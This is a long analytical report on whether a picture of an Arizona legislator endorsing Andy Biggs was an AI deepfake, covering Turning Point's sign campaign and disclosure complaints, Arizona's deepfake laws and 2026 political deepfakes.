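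Because people know that fakes are common, a person can benefit from dismissing true evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend*. The Oregon case fits the term only loosely, because Fai may have sincerely believed that the flag was upright, although a sincere mistake can bring the same benefit as a lie.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether the benefit exists. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read a response, invented by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. By comparing participants who read different responses, the researchers measured how much each one changed support for the politician.

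The researchers tested two kinds of false denial. In one, the politician says there is so much fake material around that nobody can know what to believe, to get voters to withhold judgment. In the other, the politician blames opponents and the media for the story, to rally supporters. Both kinds raised support among participants of different parties and worked better than saying nothing or apologising.

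That result was for written reports, and the same denials mostly failed against video. This is probably because readers have only the reporter's word to weigh against the politician's, while viewers have seen the evidence themselves. The experiments did not settle how a denial works against a still picture on social media, like the one in Austin's case. A picture shows more than a written report but is easier to fake convincingly than a video, so the effect may lie in between.

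Video may no longer offer as much protection. The study appeared in early 2024, before most people could make realistic AI video, and a denial is more believable when everyone knows how easy faking has become. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow also found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) that warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos, but no better at spotting fake ones.

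The other reason is that journalists in Oregon rejected a genuine video. They had a rival video to go on as well as a denial, while participants in the 2024 study saw only a politician's words. A denial may be much more persuasive when it comes with fabricated proof, which AI makes easy to produce.

### How much should a politician's word count?

The experiments show that politicians can gain from a false denial, but not how often they make one, which a voter would need to know.

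Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 percent of politicians would disown a fake picture and 30 percent would disown a damaging real one. A denial then multiplies the odds that the picture is fake by 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. If the chance of a fake was 50 percent before the denial, it rises to 76 percent; if it was 10 percent, it rises to 26 percent. The denial is some evidence of a fake, but how plausible the picture was beforehand usually matters more.

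A denial is also only as reliable as the speaker's knowledge. Fai could reliably say whether she had given a speech in Minneapolis, and she said she had. She was poorly placed to know the position of a flag behind her, so the multiplier on that point should have been close to 1.

Austin is much better placed to judge, since they would know whether they had posed with the signs. A real photograph is also a far less plausible explanation than a real video was in Oregon. Someone only had to hang a flag upside down for the Fai video to be genuine. For an ordinary photograph of Austin to be genuine, a Democrat seeking re-election in a closely fought district would have had to endorse Biggs publicly and then deny it, while the photographer and anyone else present could contradict them.

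### What makes a claim strong?

The best evidence that an image is fake is usually the original to compare it with. In September 2026, a picture circulated that showed Natalie Harp, an assistant to President Trump, with long teeth and exposed gums. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Shows Natalie Harp Smiling With Prominent Teeth And Gums* (2026) compared it with the unaltered photograph, which showed what had changed. The fact-checkers also used AI detectors, but the comparison was convincing on its own.

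A case from January 2026 had even more support. The White House posted a picture of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest in Minnesota. San Mateo Daily Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* reported that her expression was neutral in the original and that her lawyer, who was there, said she had been calm throughout. The lawyer was not impartial, but Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had posted a noticeably different picture of the same arrest, so the government's own posts contradicted each other. TheWrap reported that the White House confirmed the picture was doctored, which is strong evidence because the White House had a reason to deny it.

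The Oregon outlet also thought it had an original and a witness. It lacked an original from someone with no stake in the dispute, preferably one published before the dispute began, as the television broadcast was. Witnesses also tend to notice some things, such as who gave a speech, and can easily miss others, such as which way up a flag was.

In an independent check, someone outside the dispute examines the file and publishes the method and result so that others can repeat the check. A statement that unnamed tools detected AI falls well short of this standard.

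Deletion is the weakest evidence on the list. People might delete a fake, but a threat to sue like Austin's could also make them take down a real picture. Using invented figures again, if 80 percent of people in that position would delete a fake and 60 percent would delete a real picture, the deletion multiplies the odds of a fake by only 1.3. In Oregon, the page alleging a deepfake was the one that came down.

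### How well supported is Austin's claim?

| Evidence | Status in Austin's case |
|---|---|
| Denial by the person shown | Present |
| Deletion of the posts | Present, though it is unclear who removed them |
| Independent check | Partly present: someone used AI detection tools, but the tools, the results and who ran them are unknown |
| Admission | Absent from the Biggs campaign, which denied any connection; unknown for the two activists and Turning Point |
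| Original photograph | Unknown |
| Witness to where Austin was | Unknown |

The last two gaps are less damaging than they look. A generator can produce a new picture without altering an existing one, so there may be no original to find. A witness can help when a picture shows a known place and time, as the Minneapolis video did, but it is unclear when or where the scene in the Austin picture was supposed to have happened. Nobody can account for every hour in which Austin might have held a sign.

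The missing test results are a bigger problem, and they would have been easy to publish. Rummel and Barchenger handled the uncertainty better than the Oregon outlet because their headline attributes the word "deepfakes" to the lawmaker. Later reports that stated as fact that the picture was AI-generated went beyond the published evidence, even if they were right.

Austin's complaint makes three claims, some better supported than others. Austin very likely never posed with the signs. AI probably generated the picture, but that conclusion depends on unpublished tests and on how unlikely a lookalike would be. The claim that someone deliberately copied Austin is the weakest, since it rests mainly on the resemblance.

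If the picture was an ordinary photograph, the people who posted it could easily have answered all of this by naming the photographer, releasing the full-size file or introducing the Biggs supporter in it, who would have had good reason to object to being called a fake. No such person appears in Gomez's account, published ten days after KJZZ's report. That absence supports Austin a little more than the deletion does, although a private person might well have preferred to stay out of a political fight.

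## Who ran the "Democrats for Biggs" campaign, and were there Democrats in it?

Turning Point PAC - Arizona paid for the signs, as their small print stated. Gomez reported that the people promoted online as Democrats for Biggs had left the Democratic Party years earlier.

### The signs

The signs were blue, the Democratic Party's usual colour, with the slogan in English or Spanish. Reddit users posted photographs and accounts of them from South Phoenix, Laveen (in southwest Phoenix), Mesa and Chandler. One person in Chandler claimed they stood at nearly every intersection on a morning commute, but there is no reliable count. Swarner called them yard signs, which are usually small, though campaigns often use bigger ones at road junctions.

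A driver passing one of these signs would have noticed the colour and slogan, but probably not the payer's name. L'Heureux described a similar trick by Jay Feely, the Republican nominee in Arizona's 1st Congressional District. Feely paid for signs that seemed at first glance to come from his Democratic opponent, Amish Shah. They copied the lettering and colours of Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist mayor of New York, and only a tiny line at the bottom named Feely's campaign. The Biggs signs were milder because they did not imitate a particular opponent's advertising, but they also used the other party's look, and a reader had to check the small print to learn that a conservative group had paid for them.

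### Who were the promoted Democrats?

Gomez's finding is about party registration. Arizona allows reporters to inspect voter registration files, which show each voter's party, so the claim is easy to test for anyone who has the names. It is unclear how Gomez tested it, how many people the campaign promoted, who promoted them, or what Turning Point said in reply. The people promoted may themselves have described leaving the party, as converts in political advertising often do.

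The Arizona Mirror picked up the story three days later. *Sham support* (Small, 2026), the next day's edition of the site's newsletter, reprinted Gomez's opening paragraphs under a headline denying that any "Democrats for Biggs" movement existed. The headline was stronger, but the newsletter added no reporting. Gomez had shown that the campaign's promoted supporters were not current Democrats, which is good evidence against an organised movement but weak evidence about the state's 1.2 million registered Democrats.

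### Could the slogan have been true anyway?

At least some registered Democrats almost certainly supported Biggs. If only 2 percent of Arizona's registered Democrats preferred him, that would be about 24,000 people, and a few percent of each party's voters cross over in most American elections. Registration is also a rough guide to party loyalty. Some people vote Republican for years without updating their registration, and some who have left the Democratic Party still think of themselves as the kind of Democrat it used to have.

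Turning Point could also say that the slogan was an appeal to Democrats rather than a statement about them, and that campaigns often pay for groups like this. In 2024, for example, Kamala Harris's presidential campaign ran its own "Republicans for Harris" programme, and people didn't generally expect Republicans to have founded it independently.

The comparison with Harris gives Turning Point limited support, because her campaign could name people who were Republicans at the time, including John Giles, then the mayor of Mesa, while the Biggs signs named nobody. The organisers would presumably have used current Democrats if they had suitable ones willing to appear. Their choice of former Democrats therefore suggests that willing Democrats were scarce, or at least that the organisers had not found any they wanted to feature, though there may have been some.

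The slogan was defensible as a bare statement, but it was misleading as advertising because it suggested that people still in the party wanted Biggs. That claim was surprising and might have made him look moderate. "Former Democrats for Biggs" would have been accurate but a weaker message, since independent voters already know that people who leave a party often support the other side.

### The complaints about the signs

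It is unclear who filed the complaints Beck reported. The only allegation with a known basis is that the payer's name was too small, and that does not depend on whether the slogan was true.

Gregg Leslie, who directs the First Amendment Clinic at Arizona State University, explained why to L'Heureux. The constitutional right to free speech strongly protects a campaign sign's claims, even misleading ones. Arizona does require a notice of who paid, which must cover one-tenth of the sign's height. That is 2.4 inches on a 24-inch yard sign and almost five inches on a four-foot roadside sign. Because the rule is a proportion, anyone could check it from a photograph taken straight on. Leslie was not troubled by how little the law requires. "It's messy, but it's part of democracy," he said.

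The reports differ on who would decide the complaints. Beck named the Secretary of State, while L'Heureux expected a ruling from the Citizens Clean Elections Commission. Both could be right, because the Secretary of State receives ordinary campaign finance complaints and can refer them to the attorney general, while the commission enforces a separate law on donor disclosure. Where a complaint goes depends on which rule it cites, and that is not established for these complaints.

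It is also unclear whether either office ever ruled. According to L'Heureux, the commission could only impose a fine, so the signs would have stayed up even after a ruling against Turning Point. With about six weeks left before the election, a committee with plenty of money could have treated a fine as an advertising cost.

### How much did Turning Point spend?

By October 19, Turning Point had an $18 million media campaign supporting Biggs, according to *Turning Point USA*, the Arizona Capitol Times' page of stories about the group. That is a little more than $4 for each active registered voter in Arizona. Biggs trailed Hobbs in both fundraising and spending, and the outside money helped him narrow the gap.

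The signs were probably a tiny part of the effort. At an assumed price of $5 each, ten thousand yard signs would cost $50,000, or about 0.3 percent of $18 million. They drew news coverage far out of proportion to that share, though much of it was about who had paid for them.

It is unclear which Turning Point body paid the $18 million. Arizona Capitol Times attributed it to Turning Point USA, probably as shorthand for the affiliates that can legally back candidates, so the total can't safely be attributed to Turning Point PAC - Arizona alone.

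The group had supported Biggs since the start of his campaign. Turning Point Action and a committee called Turning Point PAC hosted a launch event for him in May 2025, according to a photo caption in Small's newsletter. State filings from those weeks show ten payments for text messages, digital advertising, printing and other media, totaling $458,611.85. Most of that was a single media purchase of $352,000 on June 2.

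That early money did not win him the governorship. Three days after the November election, Arizona Capitol Times reported that Turning Point's candidates had lost heavily, and that some blamed the national mood while others blamed Turning Point.

### The donor disclosure complaints

The 2025 payments led to at least two complaints under the Voters' Right to Know Act, which Arizona voters passed in 2022 as Proposition 211. The act is meant to stop donors from concealing their identities by giving through organisations. If a donor gives to one group, and that group gives to a second group that buys the advertising, the second group must report the original donor. A group must do this once it spends $50,000 on media in a statewide race, and only for donors who gave more than $5,000.

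Unity Rising USA, a student-led Democratic committee, filed the first of the two complaints. Its director, Jacob George, alleged that neither Turning Point Action nor Turning Point PAC had filed any report under the Act, according to Raw Story's *Charlie Kirk's Turning Point USA hit with accusations it violated election law*. Turning Point Action had given Turning Point PAC $500,000 for pro-Biggs media, and without a report voters could not see who had originally provided the money. George also alleged that the groups' advertising left out the names of their three largest donors, which the Act requires. Turning Point Action did not respond to Raw Story's request for comment.

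George had a partisan interest in the complaint, but the filing dates support part of it. The complaint alleged that no report from Turning Point PAC existed. The PAC filed its first report on July 29, 2025, probably a few days or weeks after the complaint.

On May 7, an Arizona voter, whose name is blacked out in the public copy, sent the commission a complaint about the delay, *Verified Complaint Under the Voters' Right to Know Act* (2026). The committee's spending passed $50,000 on May 22, 2025. Allowing five working days and a public holiday, the voter calculated that the report was due on May 30 and was therefore sixty days late. The report also listed $18,919.17 less spending than the committee's own records. It left out four printing bills and listed $30,000 of payments on a day when the records showed $40,000.

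The voter counted fourteen more violations, one for each additional $25,000 that the committee spent without filing a new report. This is the weakest part of the complaint. The voter conceded that, on a literal reading, the duty to file follow-up reports begins only after the first report, but argued that the penalty would be the same either way, between one and three times the undisclosed amount, or about $459,000 to $1.38 million. That assumes the whole sum counts as undisclosed, although the committee reported most of it two months late. The lateness looks much harder to contest, since the dates are in public filings.

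If the commission did not act by August 5, 2026, the voter planned to sue. The outcome of both complaints is unclear.

Neither is strong evidence about the signs, because the 2025 payments went through a different committee from the one whose name matches the small print. The table is based on the voter's account of the state's records. The Salt River Project is a Phoenix-area power and water utility with an elected board.

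| Committee | State ID | Races it spent on |
|---|---|---|
| Turning Point PAC | 101878 | Governor, for Biggs (May and June 2025) |
| Turning Point PAC Arizona | 101981 | A local special election (November 4, 2025) and the Salt River Project board (2026) |

The second committee is almost certainly the one behind the signs, which came after the spending in the table. It was the subject of a separate complaint to the Secretary of State in April 2026, about ordinary campaign finance rules. The same records show that Turning Point PAC - Arizona filed a disclosure report on October 29, 2025, so it existed before the December launch that ABC15 covered. At that launch, an already active committee was probably announcing its plans for 2026. Its local election in November was probably the Mesa council race in which Turning Point helped unseat Julie Spilsbury.

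This committee would also have to name its three largest donors if it passed the spending threshold. L'Heureux described a Republican committee's attack sign in Arizona that listed Airbnb as a top donor. It is unclear whether the "Democrats for Biggs" signs listed anyone besides the committee.

### What connects the signs to the pictures of Austin?

The pictures were probably connected to the sign campaign. Rummel and Barchenger described them as images of a campaign called "Demócratas por Biggs", the slogan printed on the Spanish signs, and Gomez treated the sign in the picture and the signs on the street as the same thing. The two people who posted the pictures were Turning Point activists, and a Turning Point committee paid for the signs.

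A connection with the campaign would not show that the committee ordered the pictures, and there is no public evidence that it made, paid for or approved them. A volunteer could have photographed a sign and asked an image generator to add a supporter holding it. The Biggs campaign said it had no connection to the posts, but that statement doesn't cover the committee.

Knowing whether the pictures or the signs came first could help narrow this down. The pictures were online by September 8, ten days before Gomez described a wave of signs around Phoenix. If the pictures appeared before any sign went up and still matched the printed design, whoever made them had probably seen the artwork early, which would suggest someone in the project or close to it. If signs were already on the streets in August, anybody could have copied one. The dates on the earliest Reddit photographs or the printer's invoice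 might settle the order.

The campaign had a shortage of current Democrats, so it may have had a motive to create a picture of a friendly Democrat with a sign. But a professional committee would have had good reason to avoid a face that resembled a sitting legislator from Mesa, where local people were likely to recognise it. A careless individual is therefore a little more likely to have been responsible than a planned operation, unless somebody wanted the resemblance.

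Employment records would be more useful than guesses about motive. If the committee paid either activist a salary or fee, the payment should appear in its spending reports. Those reports would not list a volunteer or someone on the payroll of Turning Point Action or Turning Point USA.

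## Did the images break Arizona law?

Arizona has two laws on political deepfakes, both from 2024. One lets people ask a judge to declare an image of them fake, and Austin would have had a reasonable case under it. The other fines people who make and distribute deceptive deepfakes of candidates shortly before an election, and the public evidence is not enough to show that anyone broke it. Austin could not have used either law to win damages or force anyone to take the pictures down.

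### The digital impersonation law

Alexander Kolodin, a Republican representative from Scottsdale, sponsored House Bill 2394, which is now section 16-1023 of Arizona's statutes. The House passed it 55–0 and the Senate 29–0, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' staff summary, *HB 2394* (2024). Hobbs signed it on May 21, 2024. Under the law, candidates could get a judge's ruling on what was real and use it in their campaigns, Howard Fischer explained in *Arizona Gov. Hobbs signs law against 'deep fakes'* (2024). Kolodin wanted to balance the fight against deepfakes with free speech, according to Axios' *How Arizona is trying to fight election deepfakes* (2024), and his bill gave candidates no right to damages.

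A candidate on the Arizona ballot can sue, and so can any other citizen of the state, within two years of learning about the image. The official text, the Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person*, sets five conditions for a *digital impersonation*:

- Someone used AI to simulate a person's likeness or voice, or to swap it for another person's.
- The maker intended to deceive people or to make reasonable viewers think the content was authentic.
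- Reasonable viewers would believe that it truly showed the person, and that the person really said or did what it showed.
- It is not commentary, parody, satire, criticism or artistic expression.
- The person neither made it nor agreed to it.

The person suing must also prove that someone published the impersonation without their consent. They must then prove either that the publisher gave no reasonable notice that the image was fake or disputed, or that the fakery would not have been obvious to a reasonable person. Read literally, the law can cover a labelled fake if it looks real enough. The publisher need not have known that the image was fake.

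Platforms are not liable for what their users post. If the impersonation is part of a paid advertisement, only those who originated, ordered, placed or paid for it can be defendants. Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona’s new deepfake law is well-Intentioned, but fatally flawed* (2024) objected that this protects a publisher that takes money to run an advertisement it knows is fake.

A successful plaintiff normally gets only a declaration, the court's formal statement that the image is a digital impersonation. To get a permanent declaration, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. A preliminary declaration is faster, but the plaintiff must meet the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence and show one extra ground, such as being a candidate in an election within 180 days. The judge must rule within two working days of receiving the papers, and can do so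 even if the publisher never appears.

A court can award damages or order someone to stop publishing only if the image is sexual and the person depicted is not a public figure. Rose Law Group Reporter's *Six things you need to know about Arizona’s new anti-deepfake law* concluded that most successful plaintiffs would get no "tangible relief". That is true for most victims, but a candidate can get more use out of a declaration because a campaign can put a judge's ruling in its advertisements.

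### The disclosure law

Hobbs signed Senate Bill 1359, now section 16-1024, on May 29, 2024. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Frank Carroll, told a House committee that he could make a deepfake that turned its chairman into "the most evil person in the world", according to the public radio station KAWC (2024).

The Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1359* (2024), as enacted, applies in the 90 days before an election. It bars anyone who makes a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" of a candidate on the ballot from distributing it without a clear notice that it includes AI-generated content. An image meets that definition only if it depicts the candidate and its maker knows it is false, intends it to injure the candidate's reputation, and designs it to mislead a reasonable person about what a real individual said or did. Satire, parody and online platforms are exempt.

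The fine is small. The law uses the penalty for late campaign finance reports, which the Arizona Legislature's *16-937. Failure to file; penalties; notice; suspension* sets at $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that. Someone who left a deepfake up for all 90 days would owe $2,025. An earlier version of the bill would have made a violation a class 1 misdemeanor, Arizona's most serious kind, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. A 2026 bill, the Arizona Legislature's *campaign finance; filings; penalties*, proposed raising the first daily rate to $20, but it is unclear whether it passed.

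The law does not say who enforces it. It also sets out no procedure for a politician to ask a court to step in, although Arizona Capitol Times described the fine as starting that way. In 2024, the Arizona Attorney General's Office told voters to report election deepfakes to the Secretary of State. The Secretary of State's office also collects the penalty for late reports in legislative races, so it is the most likely place for a complaint to start, though it is less certain what the office could do with one.

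Both laws probably had the same wording in September 2026 as in 2024. FindLaw's *§ 16-1024. Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions* shows no substantive change to the disclosure law by January 2025, and the 2026 edition in Counsel Stack's *§ 16-1024 — Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions* has the same opening. MultiState's *AI Policy Overview* describes a 2025 Arizona law on AI images, but that law concerns child exploitation. A later amendment is still possible, particularly to the impersonation law, whose available text dates from 2024.

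### How the laws apply to the pictures

| Question | Digital impersonation law | Disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| Does it protect Austin? | Yes, as a candidate or as a citizen of Arizona | Yes, if Austin was on the ballot, which is very likely |
| Were the posts in time? | Yes, the election was within 180 days, so Austin could seek a fast ruling | Yes, the 90-day window opened on August 5, and September 8 was 56 days before the election |
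| Was there an AI notice? | None reported | None reported |
| Must AI have made the image? | Yes | No, other digital technology also counts |
| Is sharing it enough? | Yes | No, the same person must have made it and distributed it |
| Must the poster have known it was false? | No | Yes |
| Must anyone have meant to harm Austin? | No | Yes |
| Does deletion end the matter? | No, Austin could still seek a declaration | No, but it stops the daily fine from growing |

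An ordinary photograph of a lookalike would fall outside both laws. If someone had used conventional editing software to put Austin's face on another person's body, only the disclosure law could apply.

### Would a judge have declared the pictures fake?

The biggest difficulty is that the posts probably did not name Austin. The impersonation law does not require a name, but reasonable viewers would have to believe the picture showed Austin. A court would presumably consider viewers who knew what Austin looked like, because the law protects any citizen and few people would recognize most citizens.

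An accidental resemblance is a harder case. The law requires that someone "simulated" the person's likeness, which could mean either that the maker copied Austin or that the result looks like Austin. If it means copying, Austin would need evidence such as a source photograph. Judges must read the law narrowly in favour of free discussion, which supports the copying interpretation.

The required intent is easier to prove. The maker only had to intend for viewers to believe the picture was authentic, and did not have to be targeting Austin. Someone who made an image of an invented Democrat holding a Biggs sign and passed it off as a photograph would meet this condition.

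The people who posted the picture could have argued that it was political commentary, which the law exempts. A court would probably reject that argument for a realistic picture that viewers were meant to take as real. If "commentary" covered every image with a political message, the law would be almost useless to the candidates it was written to protect.

Austin would also have needed better technical evidence than anyone has published. To get a fast ruling, Austin should have brought a saved copy of the images, the name and result of each detection tool, and preferably an expert.

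The two activists are the obvious defendants because they published the images. To sue Turning Point PAC, Austin would have to show that it also published them, or that they were part of an advertisement it had originated, ordered, placed or paid for. There is no report that the posts were paid advertisements.

The court could have ruled in time. Rummel and Barchenger's report appeared on Friday, September 11. If Austin had filed that day and the assigned judge had received the papers at once, the judge would have had to rule by Tuesday, September 15, seven weeks before the election.

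A ruling might still have added little, because Austin had already denied the pictures publicly and the posts were gone by September 18. Chris McIsaac, a researcher at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Arizona Capitol Times that campaigns can answer a deepfake on social media faster than any court can. Austin's quick denial did roughly that. The evidence from a longer lawsuit could have been more useful than the declaration itself. Before trial, Austin could have demanded the original file, the instructions given to the image generator and the activists' messages about it.

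Austin can still sue until about September 2028, when the two-year limit expires. Because the election is over, they would need a different ground for a fast ruling, such as irreparable harm to their reputation.

### Did anyone owe a fine?

The disclosure law covers only a person who both creates and distributes a deepfake, so the state would have to know who made the picture before it could fine anyone. An activist who received the file from someone else and posted it would not be liable, even if they knew it was fake.

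The state would also have to prove that the maker intended to injure Austin's reputation. Carroll's example was a deepfake that makes someone look evil, whereas a fake endorsement normally uses a person's good name to help somebody else. A picture of a Democratic legislator supporting Biggs could have hurt Austin badly among Democrats, but its obvious purpose was to make Biggs look acceptable. If the resemblance was accidental, the maker could not have intended to hurt Austin.

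A caption naming Austin, or messages between the activists about embarrassing a local Democrat, would have made the case much stronger. Even a caption that only mentioned a lawmaker, as Swarner's wording suggests, would help show that the maker had a real legislator in mind.

Even a successful case would have cost each person liable at most $225. The posts went up no earlier than September 1 and were gone by September 18, so the penalty would have covered at most 18 days.

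### Defamation, false light and misuse of likeness

Austin could sue under the impersonation law and also bring older legal claims, because the law doesn't limit a person's other claims. The older claims can lead to damages, but each is harder to win.

*Defamation* is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that damages their reputation. A picture can do this without naming the person if people who know them would recognise them. Austin could argue that supporting Biggs would betray their party and voters. But courts have often been reluctant to treat a false report of someone's politics as defamatory, because supporting either major party is not disgraceful.

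Austin is also a public official. Since the US Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, officials who sue over statements about their public conduct have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Whoever generated the picture knew that nobody had posed for it, but may not have known that people would think it showed Austin. An activist who believed the picture was genuine would have a good defence. Arizona allows one year to sue for defamation, so that deadline falls in September 2027.

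A claim for *false light* would probably fail. False light covers publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of someone, even if it does not damage their reputation. In *Godbehere v. Phoenix Newspapers* (1989), the Arizona Supreme Court barred public officials from bringing false light claims over publications about their public life or duties, and endorsing a candidate for governor is part of a legislator's public life.

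Misuse of likeness is closest to what Austin reportedly threatened to sue over. Arizona courts recognise a *right of publicity*, which lets people object when others exploit their identity without permission. It works best against companies that use a face to sell products. The law firm Haynes Boone's overview, *As deepfakes proliferate legal protections struggle to keep pace*, notes that deepfakes raise both publicity and free speech issues, and courts give political messages more protection than product advertising.

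A North Carolina state senator had a stronger claim than Austin's. DeAndrea Salvador sued several companies in federal court in August 2025, saying they had used AI to alter her TED Talk for a campaign promoting energy-efficient appliances in Latin America (Route Fifty, *North Carolina lawmaker sues over AI-generated ad campaign*, 2025). She could point to a commercial purpose and to the original recording, whereas Austin's dispute is over a political picture for which nobody has publicly identified a source photograph.

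### Did Austin sue?

There is no sign that the images broke Arizona law. Gomez reported only a threat on September 18, and Swarner's September 30 item mentions no lawsuit. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026), published on October 2, links to a September 14 Axios story from Mesa. That story's web address indicates only that Arizona's deepfake law "could be tested" in the East Valley, the part of greater Phoenix that includes Mesa.

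Austin probably did not win a declaration before the election, because its main benefit would have been publicity and they would likely have announced it. They may still have filed quietly. Plaintiffs file under the impersonation law in the superior court of their home county, so any case should appear on the Maricopa County docket. The complaints Beck reported were about the signs, and there is no evidence that anyone also complained to the state about the pictures.

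A threat costs much less than a lawsuit, and other candidates made similar threats that year. In Wisconsin, lawyers for the Democratic congressional candidate Rebecca Cooke sent her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, a cease-and-desist letter over a video that attributed invented words to her. Walker reported that Van Orden answered with an AI-generated duck shouting "cease and desist". Austin's threat may already have succeeded if its aim was to get the posts taken down, although nobody has established that it caused the deletion.

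### How the laws have worked so far

Neither law has much of a record. Kolodin told Arizona Capitol Times that nobody needed to enforce his during the 2024 election.

The first prominent test was a six-second video of Hobbs, posted on X on October 17, 2025. Someone had used AI to animate her official portrait and make her appear to promise that voters "won't recognize your state" by the end of a second term. Wendy Rogers, a Republican state senator, reposted it, and it drew more than 10,000 views. People who knew Hobbs could tell the voice was not hers, but the newspaper judged the video realistic enough to fool an average voter.

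The newspaper concluded that the video violated neither law. It was clearly right about the disclosure law, because the video appeared 277 days before the primary and more than a year before the general election. Whether the video violated the impersonation law is less clear. That law has no election window for an ordinary claim, so Hobbs could have asked for a permanent declaration at any time. To get a declaration quickly, she could have argued that the video would cause irreparable harm to her reputation. But no court could have fined the maker under that law or ordered the video's removal, so a lawsuit may not be worth bringing over a fake quotation that circulates for a few days.

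Kolodin saw no need to rush into more regulation and defended what he called "the light touch". Priya Sundareshan, the Democratic leader in the state Senate, doubted that the two laws would deter anyone. Her own deepfake bill never received a hearing.

A lawsuit in July 2026 tested the law more directly. Joseph Chaplik, a former Republican legislator running for Congress, sued a political action committee for defamation. Morgan Fischer (2026), in *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC's attack ads*, reported that he accused the committee of misstating his voting record and violating Arizona's laws about AI images. The story appeared on July 15, six days before the primary. It is unclear which provisions he relied on or how the case ended.

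Chaplik was suing over a committee's own attack advertisements, so unlike Austin, he did not have to connect the committee to individual activists. Intent to injure a candidate's reputation is also easiest to prove in attack advertisements. If Chaplik's claim under the AI laws failed anyway, Austin's would look even weaker.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment generally protects political speech even when it is false, and the usual remedy is for other people to answer it. Laws that punish speech because of its content must serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass that test.

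Kolodin answered that his bill targeted impersonation, not falsehood. He compared a deepfake to someone signing his name on a loan document, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Rodriguez, who spoke for the American Civil Liberties Union, conceded that impersonation was a problem but asked for guardrails. She pointed out that Arizona's existing crime of impersonation required an intent to defraud. The comparison with a forged signature is good for a picture that copies Austin but much weaker for an invented face that happens to resemble them.

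California's laws went further than Arizona's and did badly in court. The Washington Stand's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Deepfake Law* (2025) traced one of them, AB 2839, to the reaction to an AI parody video of Kamala Harris. The law let candidates, election officials and people who had received a deepfake sue for damages or removal. It allowed satire only with a label, which would have filled the screen in the Harris video. California argued that it needed to protect its elections and that the law covered only knowing or reckless deception. Judge John Mendez found that the law still restricted too much protected speech and that public rebuttal was a less restrictive answer.

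Mendez also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to block or label such content. He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. That ruling poses little threat to Arizona's laws, because both exempt platforms.

Minnesota has a criminal ban on deepfakes meant to influence an election. The state has defended the ban in part by arguing that it does not cover parody, because a reasonable viewer would not mistake parody for reality. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the ban in a case brought by a parody maker and a Republican legislator, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. She found that the parody maker was not at risk of prosecution and that the legislator had waited too long. X, Elon Musk's social media platform, filed its own suit that April, claiming that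 the ban censors free speech, according to the Washington Examiner. The outcome of that suit is unclear.

A Colorado case over an advertisement with a deepfake of state senator Cathy Kipp raised the issue again in October 2026. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* described it as precedent-setting. The case could be a closer guide for Arizona than Minnesota's, since Colorado's 2024 law also relies on disclosure. It is unclear how Colorado answered the free-speech objection or whether the court has ruled.

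None of these decisions binds an Arizona court. But the California rulings matter most for Arizona, because appeals from federal courts in both states go to the Ninth Circuit. Ventura, a law student writing for the Arizona State Law Journal, was unsure whether Arizona's two laws would survive a challenge.

The impersonation law is probably the safer of the two from legal challenge, because a declaration under it doesn't punish anyone for political speech and leaves the image online. The law's weakest point is that a judge can issue a preliminary ruling within two days without hearing from the publisher.

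The disclosure law is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because it requires speakers to add a disclosure to their own messages and fines them if they refuse. But it exempts satire without requiring a label, and it covers only people who know that an image is false and mean to injure a candidate's reputation, which brings it close to defamation law. Those limits also make it hard to apply to the Austin pictures. If legislators removed the intent-to-injure requirement, the law could cover fake endorsements, but it would also be closer to the California law that Mendez struck down.

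## How common were such images in 2026, and do they change votes?

Campaigns and their supporters used AI fakes heavily in 2026, mostly to attack opponents. Fakes that invented support for a candidate, like the pictures of Austin, drew less attention, though a few other cases became known. There is no direct evidence that the Austin pictures changed anyone's vote, and experiments on political advertising suggest that any effect on the governor's race was tiny.

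### Invented words and acts

The fakes of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, ranged from nearly accurate to absurd. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading old social media posts. The real Talarico wrote the posts but never read them on camera, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*.

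Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, invented much more. It posted six AI ads about Talarico over several days, Tuquero reported in June (*AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, 2026). In one, which drew millions of views, he wears a dress and sings about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". In another, he is a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". In an ad from his opponent, Ken Paxton, Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). Paxton also mixed real statements with inaccurate ones, as Walker noted. A mixture is harder to rebut than pure invention because the candidate has to admit to part of it.

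In August, Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin posted a video in which a deepfake of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, said she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". *Cooke calls Van Orden's AI deepfake videos defamatory, threatens legal action* (Epperson, 2026) reported that he posted several such videos, which copied both her face and her voice, and that her lawyers argued they met the legal standard for defamation. Cooke's complaint avoids most of the difficulties in Austin's because nobody disputed whom the videos depicted, Van Orden had posted them on his own account, and the invented quotation was plainly meant to make her look bad.

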